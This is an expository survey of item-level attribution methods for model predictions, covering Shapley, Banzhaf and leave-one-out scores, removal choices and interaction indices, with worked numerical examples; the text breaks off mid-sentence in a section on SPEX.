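# Measuring how much a model depends on each item in its input: attribution for posts, documents and tokens

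## What an item-level attribution is

An item-level attribution is a list of scores, one for each separable part of a model's input. Each score describes how much the model's output depends on that part. The parts, or items, may be a person's posts, the documents returned by a search system, or the events in a bank account's history. The scores apply to one input and one output. If a classifier assigns a probability to one person's posts, the scores describe how much that probability depends on each post. They don't show how the classifier treats people in general.

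Most of these methods come from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a joint gain among the players who produced it. Here the items are the players and the model's output is the gain. The basic operation is to run the model again without some of the items and see how the output changes.

### Three inputs made of many items

*Reading Between the Signs* (Blum, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier on De Kindertelefoon, a Dutch help forum for adolescents. The classifier takes a history of up to 30 of a user's posts and replies, ending before the first post in which the user expresses suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and predicts whether such a post will follow. A language network turns each post or reply into a vector, and a recurrent network combines the vectors by processing them one after another and carrying a running state forward. The paper then gives every post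 and reply a score. In its example of a fictitious user with ten posts and replies, the two that stand out are a post about school being too much and a reply to someone who had asked for tips against self-harm.

A language model that answers from documents has the same structure. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) studies a model that receives a question and a context, such as a news article or a Wikipedia page, and writes a response. The items are mostly single sentences, though they could also be documents, paragraphs or words. The paper calls the task of scoring them context attribution.

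The third example comes from fraud detection. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) examines a recurrent model that uses the events in a bank account to score the risk that a criminal has taken it over. Each event gets its own attribution. Fraud analysts who looked at the results recognised a typical takeover pattern: an enrolment, then a login, then a transaction.

The word "then" matters in that last example because order may carry information in a sequence, though not in a set. A model is permutation invariant if shuffling its input items leaves the output unchanged. *Learning to Represent and Predict Sets with Deep Neural Networks* (2021) defines this property as f(X) = f(XP) for every permutation matrix P. Some models have it by construction. For example, the architecture in *Deep Sets* (2017) transforms each item separately, adds up the results and passes the sum through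 another network, so the order of the items doesn't affect the output.

Whether the items form an unordered set is a separate question from whether the model treats them as one. Five retrieved documents may have no natural order, but a language model still reads them as one string of tokens. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023), a paper on scoring long inputs to language models, cites earlier evidence that the position of the correct passage in a long context affects how well a model answers. Blum and colleagues say that their design for the forum classifier assumes the order of posts is informative. Their test gives this only slight support, since the recurrent component raised balanced accuracy (the average of the hit rates on the two classes) by 0.02, about as much as the results varied between test splits.

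### The value function

Scoring items requires a rule that gives the model's output for any selection of them. Let N be the set of all n items in an input, and call any subset S of N a coalition. The value function v(S) is the model's output, as a single number, when only the items in S are kept. Thus v(N) is the output on the full input, and v(∅), the base value, is the output when every item is removed.

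For a classifier, the number being attributed is usually the probability of a class. A language model returns text, so the number has to be defined another way. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the probability that the model would generate its original response again from the reduced context. Enouen and colleagues consider both the probability of an answer and its logarithm. The value function also depends on how an item is removed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the sentence, while Bento and colleagues replace the event with average values from the training data. These choices define different value functions, which can yield different scores for the same model and input.

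Everything else follows from v. The marginal contribution of item i to a coalition S that does not yet contain it is

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

An item has a marginal contribution for each coalition it could join, and these contributions can differ. For example, a post about trouble at school may change a classifier's output a lot on its own but hardly at all when added to four similar posts. An item's score has to reduce these contributions to a single number.

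### Three ways to turn marginal contributions into one score

The leave-one-out score uses a single coalition, the one that contains everything else:

LOOᵢ = v(N) − v(N∖{i}).

It is the drop in output when item i alone disappears.

The Shapley value averages over orders. Imagine the items joining an empty input one at a time, in an order drawn at random, and record how much the output changes when i arrives. The average of that change over all n! orders is

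φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S without i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i: there are |S|! ways to arrange those that come before and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those that come after. These are orders of joining, and they have nothing to do with the order in which the model reads. If posts 2 and 7 are the ones present, the model reads 2 before 7 whichever of them joined first.

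The Banzhaf value drops the orders and gives every coalition the same weight:

βᵢ = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) · Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

again over all coalitions without i. This amounts to tossing a fair coin for each of the other items to decide whether it is present. With many items, nearly all coalitions drawn this way contain about half of them. The Shapley value gives each coalition size the same total weight, so very small and very large coalitions count for much more. Enouen and colleagues also tried a biased coin that keeps each item with a probability of 10 per cent.

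Both averages run over 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions per item, more than 500 million for a history of 30 posts, so in practice researchers estimate them.

### Three posts, worked in full

Suppose a classifier reads three posts, A, B and C, and gives these probabilities:

| Posts kept | v |
|---|---|
| none | 0.10 |
| A | 0.50 |
| B | 0.40 |
| C | 0.10 |
| A, B | 0.60 |
| A, C | 0.50 |
| B, C | 0.40 |
| A, B, C | 0.60 |

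Three posts can be added to the input in six orders. In the order A, B, C, adding post A raises the output from 0.10 to 0.50, adding B raises it to 0.60, and adding C doesn't change it.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
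| C, B, A | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |

The Shapley values sum to 0.50, the difference between the base value of 0.10 and the full output of 0.60. They must, because each row of the table goes from 0.10 to 0.60 and so sums to 0.50.

The leave-one-out scores are 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 for A, 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 for B, and 0.60 − 0.60 = 0 for C. They sum to 0.30, which is 0.20 less than the 0.50 that A and B jointly add, because A and B overlap. Alone, A adds 0.40 and B adds 0.30, so their interaction is 0.50 − 0.70 = −0.20. The Shapley value splits this overlap between them, subtracting 0.10 from what each adds alone. Leave-one-out subtracts the full 0.20 from each, so it counts the overlap twice.

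The Banzhaf values here are 0.30, 0.20 and 0, the same as the Shapley values. They match because no more than two posts interact in this example, but they can differ when three or more do. For example, suppose a classifier's output jumps from 0 to 1 when at least one of three posts is present. The Shapley value gives each post 1/3. The Banzhaf value gives each 1/4, because adding a post changes the output for only one of the four coalitions it could join, and the three scores sum to 3/4. Leave-one-out gives all three posts zero.

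### The four axioms

The usual case for the Shapley value is that it is the only scoring rule with four properties.

*Efficiency* means that the scores sum to v(N) − v(∅). The three posts' scores therefore sum to the full rise of 0.50. The base value of 0.10 is not attributed to any post, because the classifier would return it for a user who had written nothing.

*Symmetry* means that two items get the same score if they make the same difference to every coalition that contains neither. Two identical reviews among the retrieved documents should therefore score equally, provided their positions don't affect the model's output. If the model gives more weight to whichever review comes first, the copies make different contributions and the axiom does not apply to them.

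Under the *null player* property, an item gets zero if adding it to a coalition never changes the output, as with post C. This condition is far stronger than a leave-one-out score of zero because it covers all coalitions.

*Linearity.* If one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. For example, a post's score for the average of two classifiers is the average of its scores for each. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses this property in a method for paying the writers of documents that a language model summarises. The method values a document separately for each search query and then adds up the results. The logarithm is not linear, so scores for a probability do not convert into scores for its logarithm.

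The leave-one-out score and the Banzhaf value also satisfy symmetry, null player and linearity. Of the three, only the Shapley value satisfies efficiency, and how much that matters depends on the use. Dividing a fixed sum among authors requires shares that add up to that sum. Efficiency isn't needed to find out what the classifier would have returned without one particular post, because the leave-one-out score already gives the exact answer.

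### From game theory to model predictions

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes it as an advance evaluation of a player's prospects in a game with several players. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, called it a measure of a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". The Banzhaf value came from work on voting power by Lionel Penrose in 1946 and John Banzhaf in 1965.

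Statisticians later used Shapley's formula to divide a regression's goodness of fit among its variables, refitting the regression for every subset. This measures a variable's importance across a whole dataset. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) applied the formula to single predictions of a fixed classifier. It argued that existing general methods were flawed because they hid one input value at a time, and gave the expression "1 OR 1" as an example. If either 1 is hidden, the result is still certain to be 1, so such a method gives both values zero importance. The Shapley value avoids this problem by considering all subsets, including the one where both values are hidden. The chance of the result being 1 is then 3/4, and it rises to 1 when at least one value is known. The Shapley value divides this difference of 1/4 equally,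 giving 1/8 to each value.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) named the approach SHAP, as most practitioners know it. The paper showed that six existing explanation methods share one form, a base value plus one number for each feature that is present. It also proved that, within that form, only the Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The base value and the features' numbers must add up to the model's output; an absent feature must get zero; and if a model changes so that a feature's marginal contributions grow or stay the same, its number must not fall.

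The proof takes the value function v as given, which is the main criticism Sundararajan and Najmi make in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2020). Researchers had filled in missing features in several ways, each defining a different v, and the results differed widely. One common choice averages over the feature values that tend to occur together. In a linear model of diabetes progression that didn't use seven of its ten features, this choice still gave those seven non-zero scores. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that having so many versions makes the uniqueness result meaningless. That goes a little far, since the theorem does determine the scores once v is fixed. But it doesn't determine which v to use, so a paper that reports "the Shapley values" of a prediction without specifying v hasn't fully defined them.

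These early papers scored features, such as age or blood pressure, which every patient has. Posts and documents vary in number and content from one input to the next. The same formulas still apply, because they require only that a player can be present or absent. Replacing a missing post is harder than replacing a missing blood pressure, because there is no obvious substitute like the average.

### Two neighbouring questions

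Researchers also use Shapley values to find out which training examples shaped a model. In that case the players are the training examples, and removing one means retraining the model without it or approximating the result. In item-level attribution, the trained model's weights never change. For example, the forum classifier learned from other users' histories, but a score for one girl's post about school measures only how the classifier's output for her depends on that post. It doesn't identify which users' histories led the classifier to respond to such posts. Ye and Yoganarasimhan make the same distinction between their work and studies that assign value to language models' training text.

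The other question is whether a document supports a statement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this corroborative attribution, whereas contributive attribution identifies what led the model to produce the statement. The two can give different results. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, that sentence has a high contributive score even though nothing in the context supports the claim. If a model answers from in-weight knowledge, the information it retains from training, a retrieved document may fully support the answer and still have a contributive score close to zero, because the model would have written the same thing without it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the first kind of mismatch to detect errors. They treat a statement as less likely to be accurate when the sentences that produced it do not support it, and they found that showing a language model those sentences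 greatly improved its ability to check its own claims.

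## Deciding what counts as an item, an output and a removal

Computing a score requires deciding where one item ends and the next begins, which number to take from the model, and what input the model receives when an item is removed. Together these decisions define the value function, and each can change the result.

*Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2026) tests language models that stand in for shoppers in market research. One question asks the model to choose between flight A and flight B, where one costs $200 and takes five hours and the other costs $350 and takes two. Shapley values divide the answer among the items in the question, giving each a score. Mohammadi ignores the signs of the scores and calculates what share of the total belongs to the two prices and two travel times. For the same model, Qwen 3.8 27B, and the same sixteen versions of the question, the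 median share was 19.1 per cent when every word was an item, 40.8 per cent when the items were ten longer phrases, and 64.7 per cent when each price and time was its own item and the rest of the question was a single item.

### Choosing the items

The smallest usual item is a token, the word or fragment of a word that a language model processes as one unit. Models split text into tokens differently, so token scores are hard to compare across models. Mohammadi therefore scores words, and keeps "$200" and "5 hours" whole because a number and its unit have a single meaning together. Larger items include sentences, posts and documents. A post is a natural item in a person's history because removing it leaves a history the person could have written, while removing one word from a post may leave a sentence that nobody would write.

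Smaller items locate the evidence more precisely but require more model calls. Mohammadi needs up to 50,000 model calls to estimate scores for the 49 pieces of the flight question. Exact scores take 1,024 calls for ten phrases and 32 for five items.

Merging items can change their combined score and the scores of other items. Suppose a classifier's output rises from 0 to 1 only when three sentences are all present. Each sentence gets a Shapley value of 1/3. If the first two sentences belong to one post and the post becomes the item, the post and the third sentence each get 1/2. The post scores less than the 2/3 its sentences had between them, and the third sentence scores more although it hasn't changed. Merging changes Shapley values in this way only when three or more items interact. In the earlier example with posts A, B and C, merging A and B gives 0.50, exactly the sum of their separate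 Shapley values. Their leave-one-out scores, however, sum to 0.30, while removing both posts at once lowers the output by 0.50.

Merging also lets opposite effects cancel. A post with one sentence that raises the output by 0.3 and another that lowers it by 0.3 may score zero. Mohammadi gives this as one reason the share of the prices and travel times rose when the other words were merged into a single item, though he also constructs a case in which merging lowers the share. Unlike merging, adding up word scores by sentence after they are computed leaves each word's score unchanged.

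*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that lets users choose how to divide the text into items. In one example, a model decides whether to recommend a restaurant to someone who won't eat raw meat, and the restaurant's only dish is steak tartare. Scores for whole sentences identified the two relevant sentences, but didn't show whether the model had used the fact that tartare was the only dish. The user then split the sentences into phrases such as "signature and only dish", and the phrases with the necessary facts received high scores. A measure of how well the scores predict the effect of removing and restoring text rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

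Boyle and colleagues also asked four people who work with AI to compare explanations built on human-chosen items with explanations from two automatic methods. The participants preferred the explanations built on human-chosen items in 64 per cent of comparisons. This is evidence that people find such explanations helpful, but not that the explanations are accurate. Redrawing the items after seeing the scores is also risky, because a user can keep redrawing them until the scores support the explanation they expected. Mohammadi recommends writing down the items and the removal method before running the model.

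### Choosing the output

For a classifier, the output is usually either the probability p of a class or its log-odds (logit), log(p / (1 − p)). Shapley values sum to v(N) − v(∅) on either scale, but whether the items' separate effects add up to their combined effect depends on the scale.

Suppose a classifier returns a probability of 0.10 for an empty history, and each of three posts multiplies the odds by nine:

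| Posts kept | Odds | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/9 | 0.10 | −2.20 |
| any one | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| any two | 9 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| all three | 81 | 0.99 | 4.39 |

In log-odds, each post adds 2.20 regardless of which others are present, so its leave-one-out score and its Shapley value are both 2.20. In probability, the first and second posts add 0.40 each and the third adds only 0.09, so each post has a Shapley value of 0.30 and a leave-one-out score of 0.09. These leave-one-out scores are low only because a probability can't go above 1, although they could be mistaken for a sign that the posts repeat one another. Many classifiers add up evidence in log-odds and convert the total to a probability at the end, which is a reason to expect fewer interactions in log-odds.

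The scale can even change which item ranks first. Suppose post A gives a probability of 0.50 alone and 0.90 together with post C, while post B gives 0.40 alone and 0.98 together with C. With three posts, the Shapley value of A minus that of B is the average of two differences: A's output minus B's when each is alone, and the same difference when each is combined with C. In probability, this average is (0.10 − 0.08) / 2 = 0.01, so A ranks slightly ahead. In log-odds, it is (0.41 − 1.69) / 2 = −0.64, so B ranks well ahead. Switching between these scales can't change a leave-one-out ranking, because that ranking depends only on the order of the outputs after each removal, and log-odds always rise when the probability rises.

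Which scale to use depends on the purpose. When Mohammadi inserted blank lines into the flight question, Google's Gemma 4 31B never gave the cheaper flight a probability above one in a thousand, but the log-odds of that choice varied over a range of 5.19, a factor of about 180 in the odds. Probabilities are enough for someone who only needs the model's choice. Log-odds are better for studying what the model responds to, because almost none of this change is visible in the probabilities.

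A model with several outputs can depend on different inputs for each. In *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness*, Kong, Yao and colleagues (2026) study a model that takes the words, sound and video of a short clip and returns a class (negative, neutral or positive) and an intensity. They computed Shapley values with text, audio and video as the three items. In a set of 20 clips, text always had the largest absolute Shapley value for the predicted class, but video had the largest for the intensity in four clips.

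When the output is text, one option, as in *ContextCite*, is to score the probability of the original response. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, take the logarithm of a ratio: the response's probability given the full prompt, divided by its probability when one prompt token is unknown. The logarithm suits generated text because a language model produces one token at a time, and the probability of a response r is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

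log P(r) = log P(r₁) + log P(r₂ | r₁) + log P(r₃ | r₁, r₂) + …

where every term also depends on the prompt. By linearity, an item's Shapley value for the whole response is then the sum of its values for the individual response tokens. Raw probabilities don't have this property, and they become tiny. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003.

If the response is held fixed, a document can get a high score even when removing it leads the model to give the same answer in different words, because the probability of the original wording falls. Judging the new answer by its content avoids this. Boyle and colleagues let users specify a rule, such as whether the answer contains or logically entails a target answer. Another approach is to measure how similar the new answer is to the original, but a similarity score doesn't show whether the answer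 became better or worse.

### When the same input gives different answers

Judging new answers introduces randomness because language models usually sample their responses. The Shapley axioms assume that v(S) is a fixed number, but two runs on the same coalition may give different values. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) work out in *llmSHAP* which axioms still hold.

Efficiency fails first. Suppose A joins before B. Then A adds v({A}) − v(∅) and B adds v({A, B}) − v({A}). The two contributions sum to v({A, B}) − v(∅) only if the two values of v({A}) cancel. If the first run on A alone gives 0.6 and the second gives 0.5, the sum is off by 0.1. Storing the first result for each coalition and using it every time solves this problem. Naudot and colleagues compare both versions with leave-one-out and with a sliding window, which computes Shapley values for a few neighbouring items at a time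 while keeping all the others:

| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, new answer for every use | no | yes | yes |
| Shapley value, stored answers | yes | yes | yes |
| Sliding window | no | no | yes |
| Leave-one-out | no | yes | yes |

The "yes" entries for symmetry and null player apply only if the sampled values happen to match. An item that the model ignores will usually still get a nonzero score, because the answers with and without it differ by chance. Storing answers doesn't help, because each coalition's value still comes from one random answer. Storing them gives exact Shapley values for a noisy value function, and Naudot and colleagues warn that it can make the model seem less random than it is.

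Averaging several answers per coalition reduces the noise, and storing the averages also keeps efficiency. Boyle and colleagues use ten answers per coalition and record the proportion that meets the user's rule. If the true proportion is 0.5, this estimate still has a standard error of about 0.16, which is larger than many of the effects being measured. Combining many coalitions averages out part of this error. Where a model's probabilities are available, reading them directly, as Mohammadi does for "A" and "B", removes the sampling error.

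### Choosing the removal

Deletion is the most direct removal, but it moves every later item forward and can leave small traces that affect the output. In the flight question, inserting four invisible characters raised the probability of the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531 for Meta's Muse Glimmer. If deleting a post leaves a blank line behind, the effect of that line could therefore be counted in the post's score.

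Deletion also has to come before the model processes the text. Language models store intermediate results for each token, and the results for later tokens may contain information from the deleted one. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) explains that everything after the deleted span therefore has to be recomputed. The same applies to models that carry a running state. *Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention* (2026) points out that once such a model has merged a statement into its state, the statement has no separate entry to remove. A recurrent classifier like the one Blum and colleagues built for forum histories therefore has to be rerun from the deleted post onwards.

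Even a clean deletion removes only the item's own text. In an example from *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), a user states their location in a conversation, and deleting that message leaves the location in later messages that drew on it. Likewise, if a girl on a forum writes about trouble at school and mentions it again in a reply, the first post's score measures only what that post adds beyond the reply.

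Masking stops the model from attending to an item but keeps it in place, so the other items don't shift position. Information about the masked item can still leak through its neighbours. Kong and colleagues hid words after a language network had encoded the whole sentence, so the encodings of the surrounding words still reflected the hidden one. They compared this with deleting the word and encoding the rest again, using the highest-ranked word in each of 728 clips. The rank correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.67 for the intensity and 0.29 for the probability of the predicted class. Leakage is not the only cause of the difference, because deletion also moved the later words and changed the fraction of text that counted as visible, which this model uses to set how much it relies on the text.

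Masking can reduce accuracy even when the hidden text is irrelevant. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) tested retrieval from contexts of 32,000 tokens. Masking irrelevant filler reduced accuracy by 46 percentage points, although leaving the same filler visible didn't reduce it. The paper's explanation is that masking leaves long gaps in the sequence of positions, which the model never encountered in training. The drop varied between models, but an irrelevant document could get a large attribution score just because masking it leaves a gap.

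A placeholder used to fill the gap left by a removed item can't be assumed to be neutral. Mohammadi replaces each missing word with an underscore and notes that a model may respond strongly to a line of underscores. In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020), replacing words with zeros gave high attribution scores to punctuation and to the word "to". Blank space can lower a model's performance more than text does. *Length Is Cheap* also used a test of general knowledge, on which one small model scored 59.1 per cent without padding, 57.5 per cent with 4,096 tokens of neutral filler and 36.0 per cent with the same amount of whitespace.

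Placeholders can also change how the model splits the input. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) examines models that process DNA, where researchers hide a letter by replacing it with N. One model, DNABERT-2, groups common runs of letters into tokens. Replacing 300 letters with N in a 512-letter sequence raised the average token count from 111.5 to 445.9. The measured effect therefore mixes the loss of the letters with a fourfold increase in tokens.

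The remaining option is to replace the item with other real content. In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) do this to explain the output of FinBERT, a model that classifies the sentiment of financial text. They replace words with neutral alternatives, so that a sentence about a company reporting strong earnings becomes one about it reporting a financial statement. The output is the probability of a positive tone minus the probability of a negative one. It rises from −0.04 for the neutral sentence to 0.94 for the original, and they attribute 0.95 of this 0.98 difference to "strong".

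With posts, the substitute could come from another person's history. The input keeps its length and looks natural, but the substitute adds evidence of its own. A post about school might score 0.2 when replaced by a post about football and −0.1 when replaced by one about self-harm, because each score compares two posts. Averaging over many substitutes makes the result depend less on any one of them, but requires choosing a distribution to draw them from.

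### When the number of items is itself a cue

Deletion changes how many items there are, and the effect of this depends on how the model combines them. Suppose a model assigns each post a number for the evidence it contains, and a history has four posts worth 3, 1, 1 and 1. A sum-pooled model, like the *Deep Sets* architecture, adds them and gets 6. A mean-pooled model averages them and gets 1.5. The leave-one-out scores are:

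| | Sum, post deleted | Mean, post deleted | Mean, post replaced by a blank worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post worth 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Each post worth 1 | 1 | −0.17 | 0.25 |

Deleting a post worth 1 raises the mean from 1.5 to 1.67, so the post gets a negative score even though its evidence is positive. In general, deleting a post worth z from n posts with mean m gives a score of (z − m) / (n − 1). Every post below the average gets a negative score, and the scores sum to zero. Replacing the post with a blank keeps the count at four and gives a score of z / n, which has the same sign as the evidence.

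Both columns for the mean-pooled model are correct. The first gives the effect of the person having written three posts instead of four, and the second gives the effect of one post having been empty. Shapley values under deletion also need an output for an empty history, which has to be chosen because the mean of no posts is undefined. Setting it at 0 gives 1.29 for the strong post and 0.07 for each weak one. The weak posts now score slightly above zero because each is sometimes added first, when there is no average to pull down.

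Sum pooling has the opposite weakness. If the model adds 0.5 for every post regardless of its content, perhaps because frequent posters were more often at risk in the training data, every deletion score includes that 0.5. Scores computed by replacing a post with another post would not include it.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

All these side effects grow as more items are removed. Because the Shapley value weights all coalition sizes equally, a third of the weight in each post's score, in a history of 30 posts, goes to adding the post to fewer than ten others. If the training data contained few histories that short, the model's output on them may be a poor guide to how it treats histories of normal length.

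The problem is well documented for images, where researchers often hide a region by blacking it out. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blacking out regions pushed predictions towards unrelated classes. The blacked-out regions also made explanations from LIME, a common method that fits a simple model to the results of many removals, indistinguishable from random ones. Vision transformers process an image as separate patches, so the hidden patches can be dropped instead, which reduced the bias substantially.

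However, when *LLM-Microscope* (2025) removed punctuation, articles and other common words from prompts, accuracy fell consistently, most of all on questions about facts scattered through long texts. The paper concludes that these tokens help to preserve the context. Part of the drop may instead come from the broken prose that remains, and the accuracy figures alone can't separate the two effects.

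Anyone who trains their own model can include inputs with missing content in the training, so that removal produces less unusual inputs. Kong and colleagues do this by hiding random spans and giving the model a learned marker for missing content. For an existing model, the practical check is to repeat the analysis with another kind of removal. When Mohammadi replaced the underscores with nothing or with random tokens, or changed the output scale, the median share of the prices and travel times stayed between 16.4 and 24.6 per cent. *SyntaxShap* (2024) compared blocking attention with inserting random tokens when testing explanations of two language models. The choice made little difference for Mistral 7B and a small one for GPT-2, and the ranking of the explanation methods stayed the same.

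The way a test removes words can change which explanation method ranks best. *Double Trouble* (2021) tested explanation methods by removing the words they had scored highest. When the test deleted those words, the best method was the one that also computed its scores by deletion. A method that computed its scores by substituting plausible words came last in that test, but first when the test substituted plausible words instead.

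## Choosing a score when items repeat or complete one another

The right score depends on how the items combine and on what the reader wants to know. Suppose five posts in a history mention the same trouble at school, and a classifier's output rises from 0 to 1 if its input includes at least one of them. Each post then has a Shapley value of 0.2. The value is also 0.2 if the output rises only when the input includes all five. But deleting one post from the full history has no effect in the first case and returns the output to 0 in the second.

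### Any one suffices, or all are needed

Suppose a group K of k ≥ 2 items holds all the evidence, so no other item ever changes the output. Under pure redundancy, v(S) is 1 if S contains at least one member of K and 0 otherwise. Under pure complementarity, v(S) is 1 if S contains every member of K and 0 otherwise.

If the k members are redundant, removing one leaves k − 1, so the output stays at 1 and the leave-one-out score is 0. If they are complementary, removing one lowers the output to 0, so the score is 1.

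The Shapley value averages an item's effect on the output over random orders of adding the items. A redundant item raises the output only if it is the first member of K to be added, and a complementary item only if it is the last. Each of the k members has a 1/k chance of being first and the same chance of being last, so its value is 1/k in both cases.

The Banzhaf value includes or excludes each of the other items by a fair coin toss. In a group of k redundant items, an item raises the output only if the other k − 1 are all absent, while in a group of k complementary items, it does so only if the other k − 1 are all present. Each of these outcomes has probability 1/2ᵏ⁻¹.

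| Score of each member of K | Any one suffices | All are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/k | 1/k |
| Banzhaf value | 1/2ᵏ⁻¹ | 1/2ᵏ⁻¹ |
| Effect alone, v({i}) − v(∅) | 1 | 0 |

Neither average shows whether items repeat or complete one another. Both also shrink as the group grows, so when many posts repeat a fact, each post gets a small score and the scores look less concentrated. In a group of five, each member's Banzhaf value is only 0.06.

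The last row of the table shows the effect of adding an item to an otherwise empty input. While leave-one-out misses items that repeat one another, this score misses texts that support an answer only in combination, as Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) point out in *TracLLM*. Computing both scores takes two model calls per item and distinguishes items that only repeat one another from items that only work together.

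The averages agree because "any one suffices" and "all are needed" are duals. The dual of any value function v is w(S) = v(N) − v(N∖S), the output the model loses without the items in S. If any one copy suffices, removing S lowers the output only if S contains every copy. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) notes that a value function and its dual always have the same Shapley values. An item's marginal contribution in the dual, when it joins the items before it, equals its contribution in the original when it joins the items after it. Reversing every order therefore turns one calculation into the other, and the Shapley value stays the same because it averages over all orders. The Banzhaf values are also equal, because the Banzhaf value gives a coalition and its complement the same weight.

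Redundant and complementary items get different scores if each of the other items is included with a probability other than one half. At 10 per cent, which Enouen and colleagues tried in one variant, two redundant items score 0.9 each and two complementary items score 0.1 each. But an item that adds 0.1 to every coalition also scores 0.1, so one score per item is still not enough to tell how the items interact.

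### Measuring the interaction of a pair

The missing information is whether two items do more or less together than separately. The pairwise interaction measures this:

v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅).

If either of two items suffices, their interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. If both are needed, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. A negative interaction means the items overlap, a positive one means they reinforce each other, and zero means their effects add up. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) treats an ordinary attribution as an interaction index that assigns zero to every group of two or more items. Item scores alone therefore omit the interaction terms that distinguish the two cases above.

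This formula looks at the pair on its own, with everything else removed. That isn't enough when a third item matters. With three items in K, the interaction of two of them depends on whether the third is there:

| Third member of K | Any one suffices | All are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | −1 | 0 |
| Present | 0 | +1 |

If all three are needed, the pair shows no interaction until the third joins. The Shapley interaction index therefore averages the interaction over coalitions T of the other items:

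I(i, j) = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] · [ v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T) ].

If i and j are treated as one item and placed in a random order with the other n − 2 items, the fraction is the probability that exactly the items in T come before the pair. As with the Shapley value, every size of T gets the same total weight.

With three items in K, the index for each pair is −1/2 if any one item suffices and +1/2 if all three are needed. For a group of k items, these values become −1/(k − 1) and +1/(k − 1), because the tied pair has to come before all the other k − 2 members in the first case and after all of them in the second. The sign now separates the two cases for any k, though the size of the index still shrinks as the group grows.

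Grabisch extended the idea from pairs to larger groups in 1997, as *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) recounts. For a group S, the difference inside the formula becomes the discrete derivative, which Grabisch and Labreuche (2007), in *Bi-capacities*, write as

Δ_S v(T) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(T ∪ L),

summed over all subsets L of S. The weights become |T|! (n − |T| − |S|)! / (n − |S| + 1)!. With a single item in S, this is the Shapley value again.

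The sign is harder to interpret for groups larger than two. *A Coopetition Index for Coalitions in Simple Games* (2024) describes the natural expectation that the index is positive when a group works only together and negative when its members can each succeed alone. This expectation fails for three items. Their interaction is the interaction of two of them with the third present, minus the interaction of the same two with the third absent. From the table above, that is 0 − (−1) = +1 if any one suffices and 1 − 0 = +1 if all are needed. A positive three-way interaction can therefore come from three copies of one fact or from three steps of one argument. In these pure cases, the interactions between pairs within the group show which it is.

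Even for pairs, a negative interaction does not prove that two posts have the same content. In the earlier example, where each of three posts multiplies the odds by nine, every interaction is zero in log-odds, but each pair's interaction index is about −0.16 in probability, purely because of the scale. An average interaction near zero is also ambiguous, because two items may overlap in some coalitions and reinforce each other in others.

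### SPEX: searching for the few interactions that matter

An input of 1,000 items has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, so methods that list every possible interaction soon become impractical. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find the large interactions without listing them all. One of its motivating examples is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Single-item methods credit "never" and "fails" separately for the positive sentiment, although the two words are positive only together, as a double negative.

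SPEX relies on the assumption that few interactions are large, and that the large ones involve few items. It expresses v through a Fourier transform for functions of present-or-absent items. Each group T has one coefficient:

F(T) = (1 / 2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| v(S),

summed over all coalitions S. This is the average output, with the sign reversed for every coalition that contains an odd number of T's members. For two redundant items, F({i}) = (0 − 1 + 1 − 1) / 4 = −1/4 and F({i, j}) = (0 − 1 − 1 + 1) / 4 = −1/4. For two complementary items, F({i}) is again −1/4, but F({i, j}) is +1/4. Multiplying F({i}) by −2 gives the Banzhaf value of 1/2, and multiplying F({i, j}) by 4 gives the interaction of −1 or +1. Kang and colleagues give conversions from the coefficients to the Shapley value and several interaction indices, so a single fit can supply all of them.

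Computing the coefficients directly would take 2ⁿ model calls. SPEX instead proceeds as follows:

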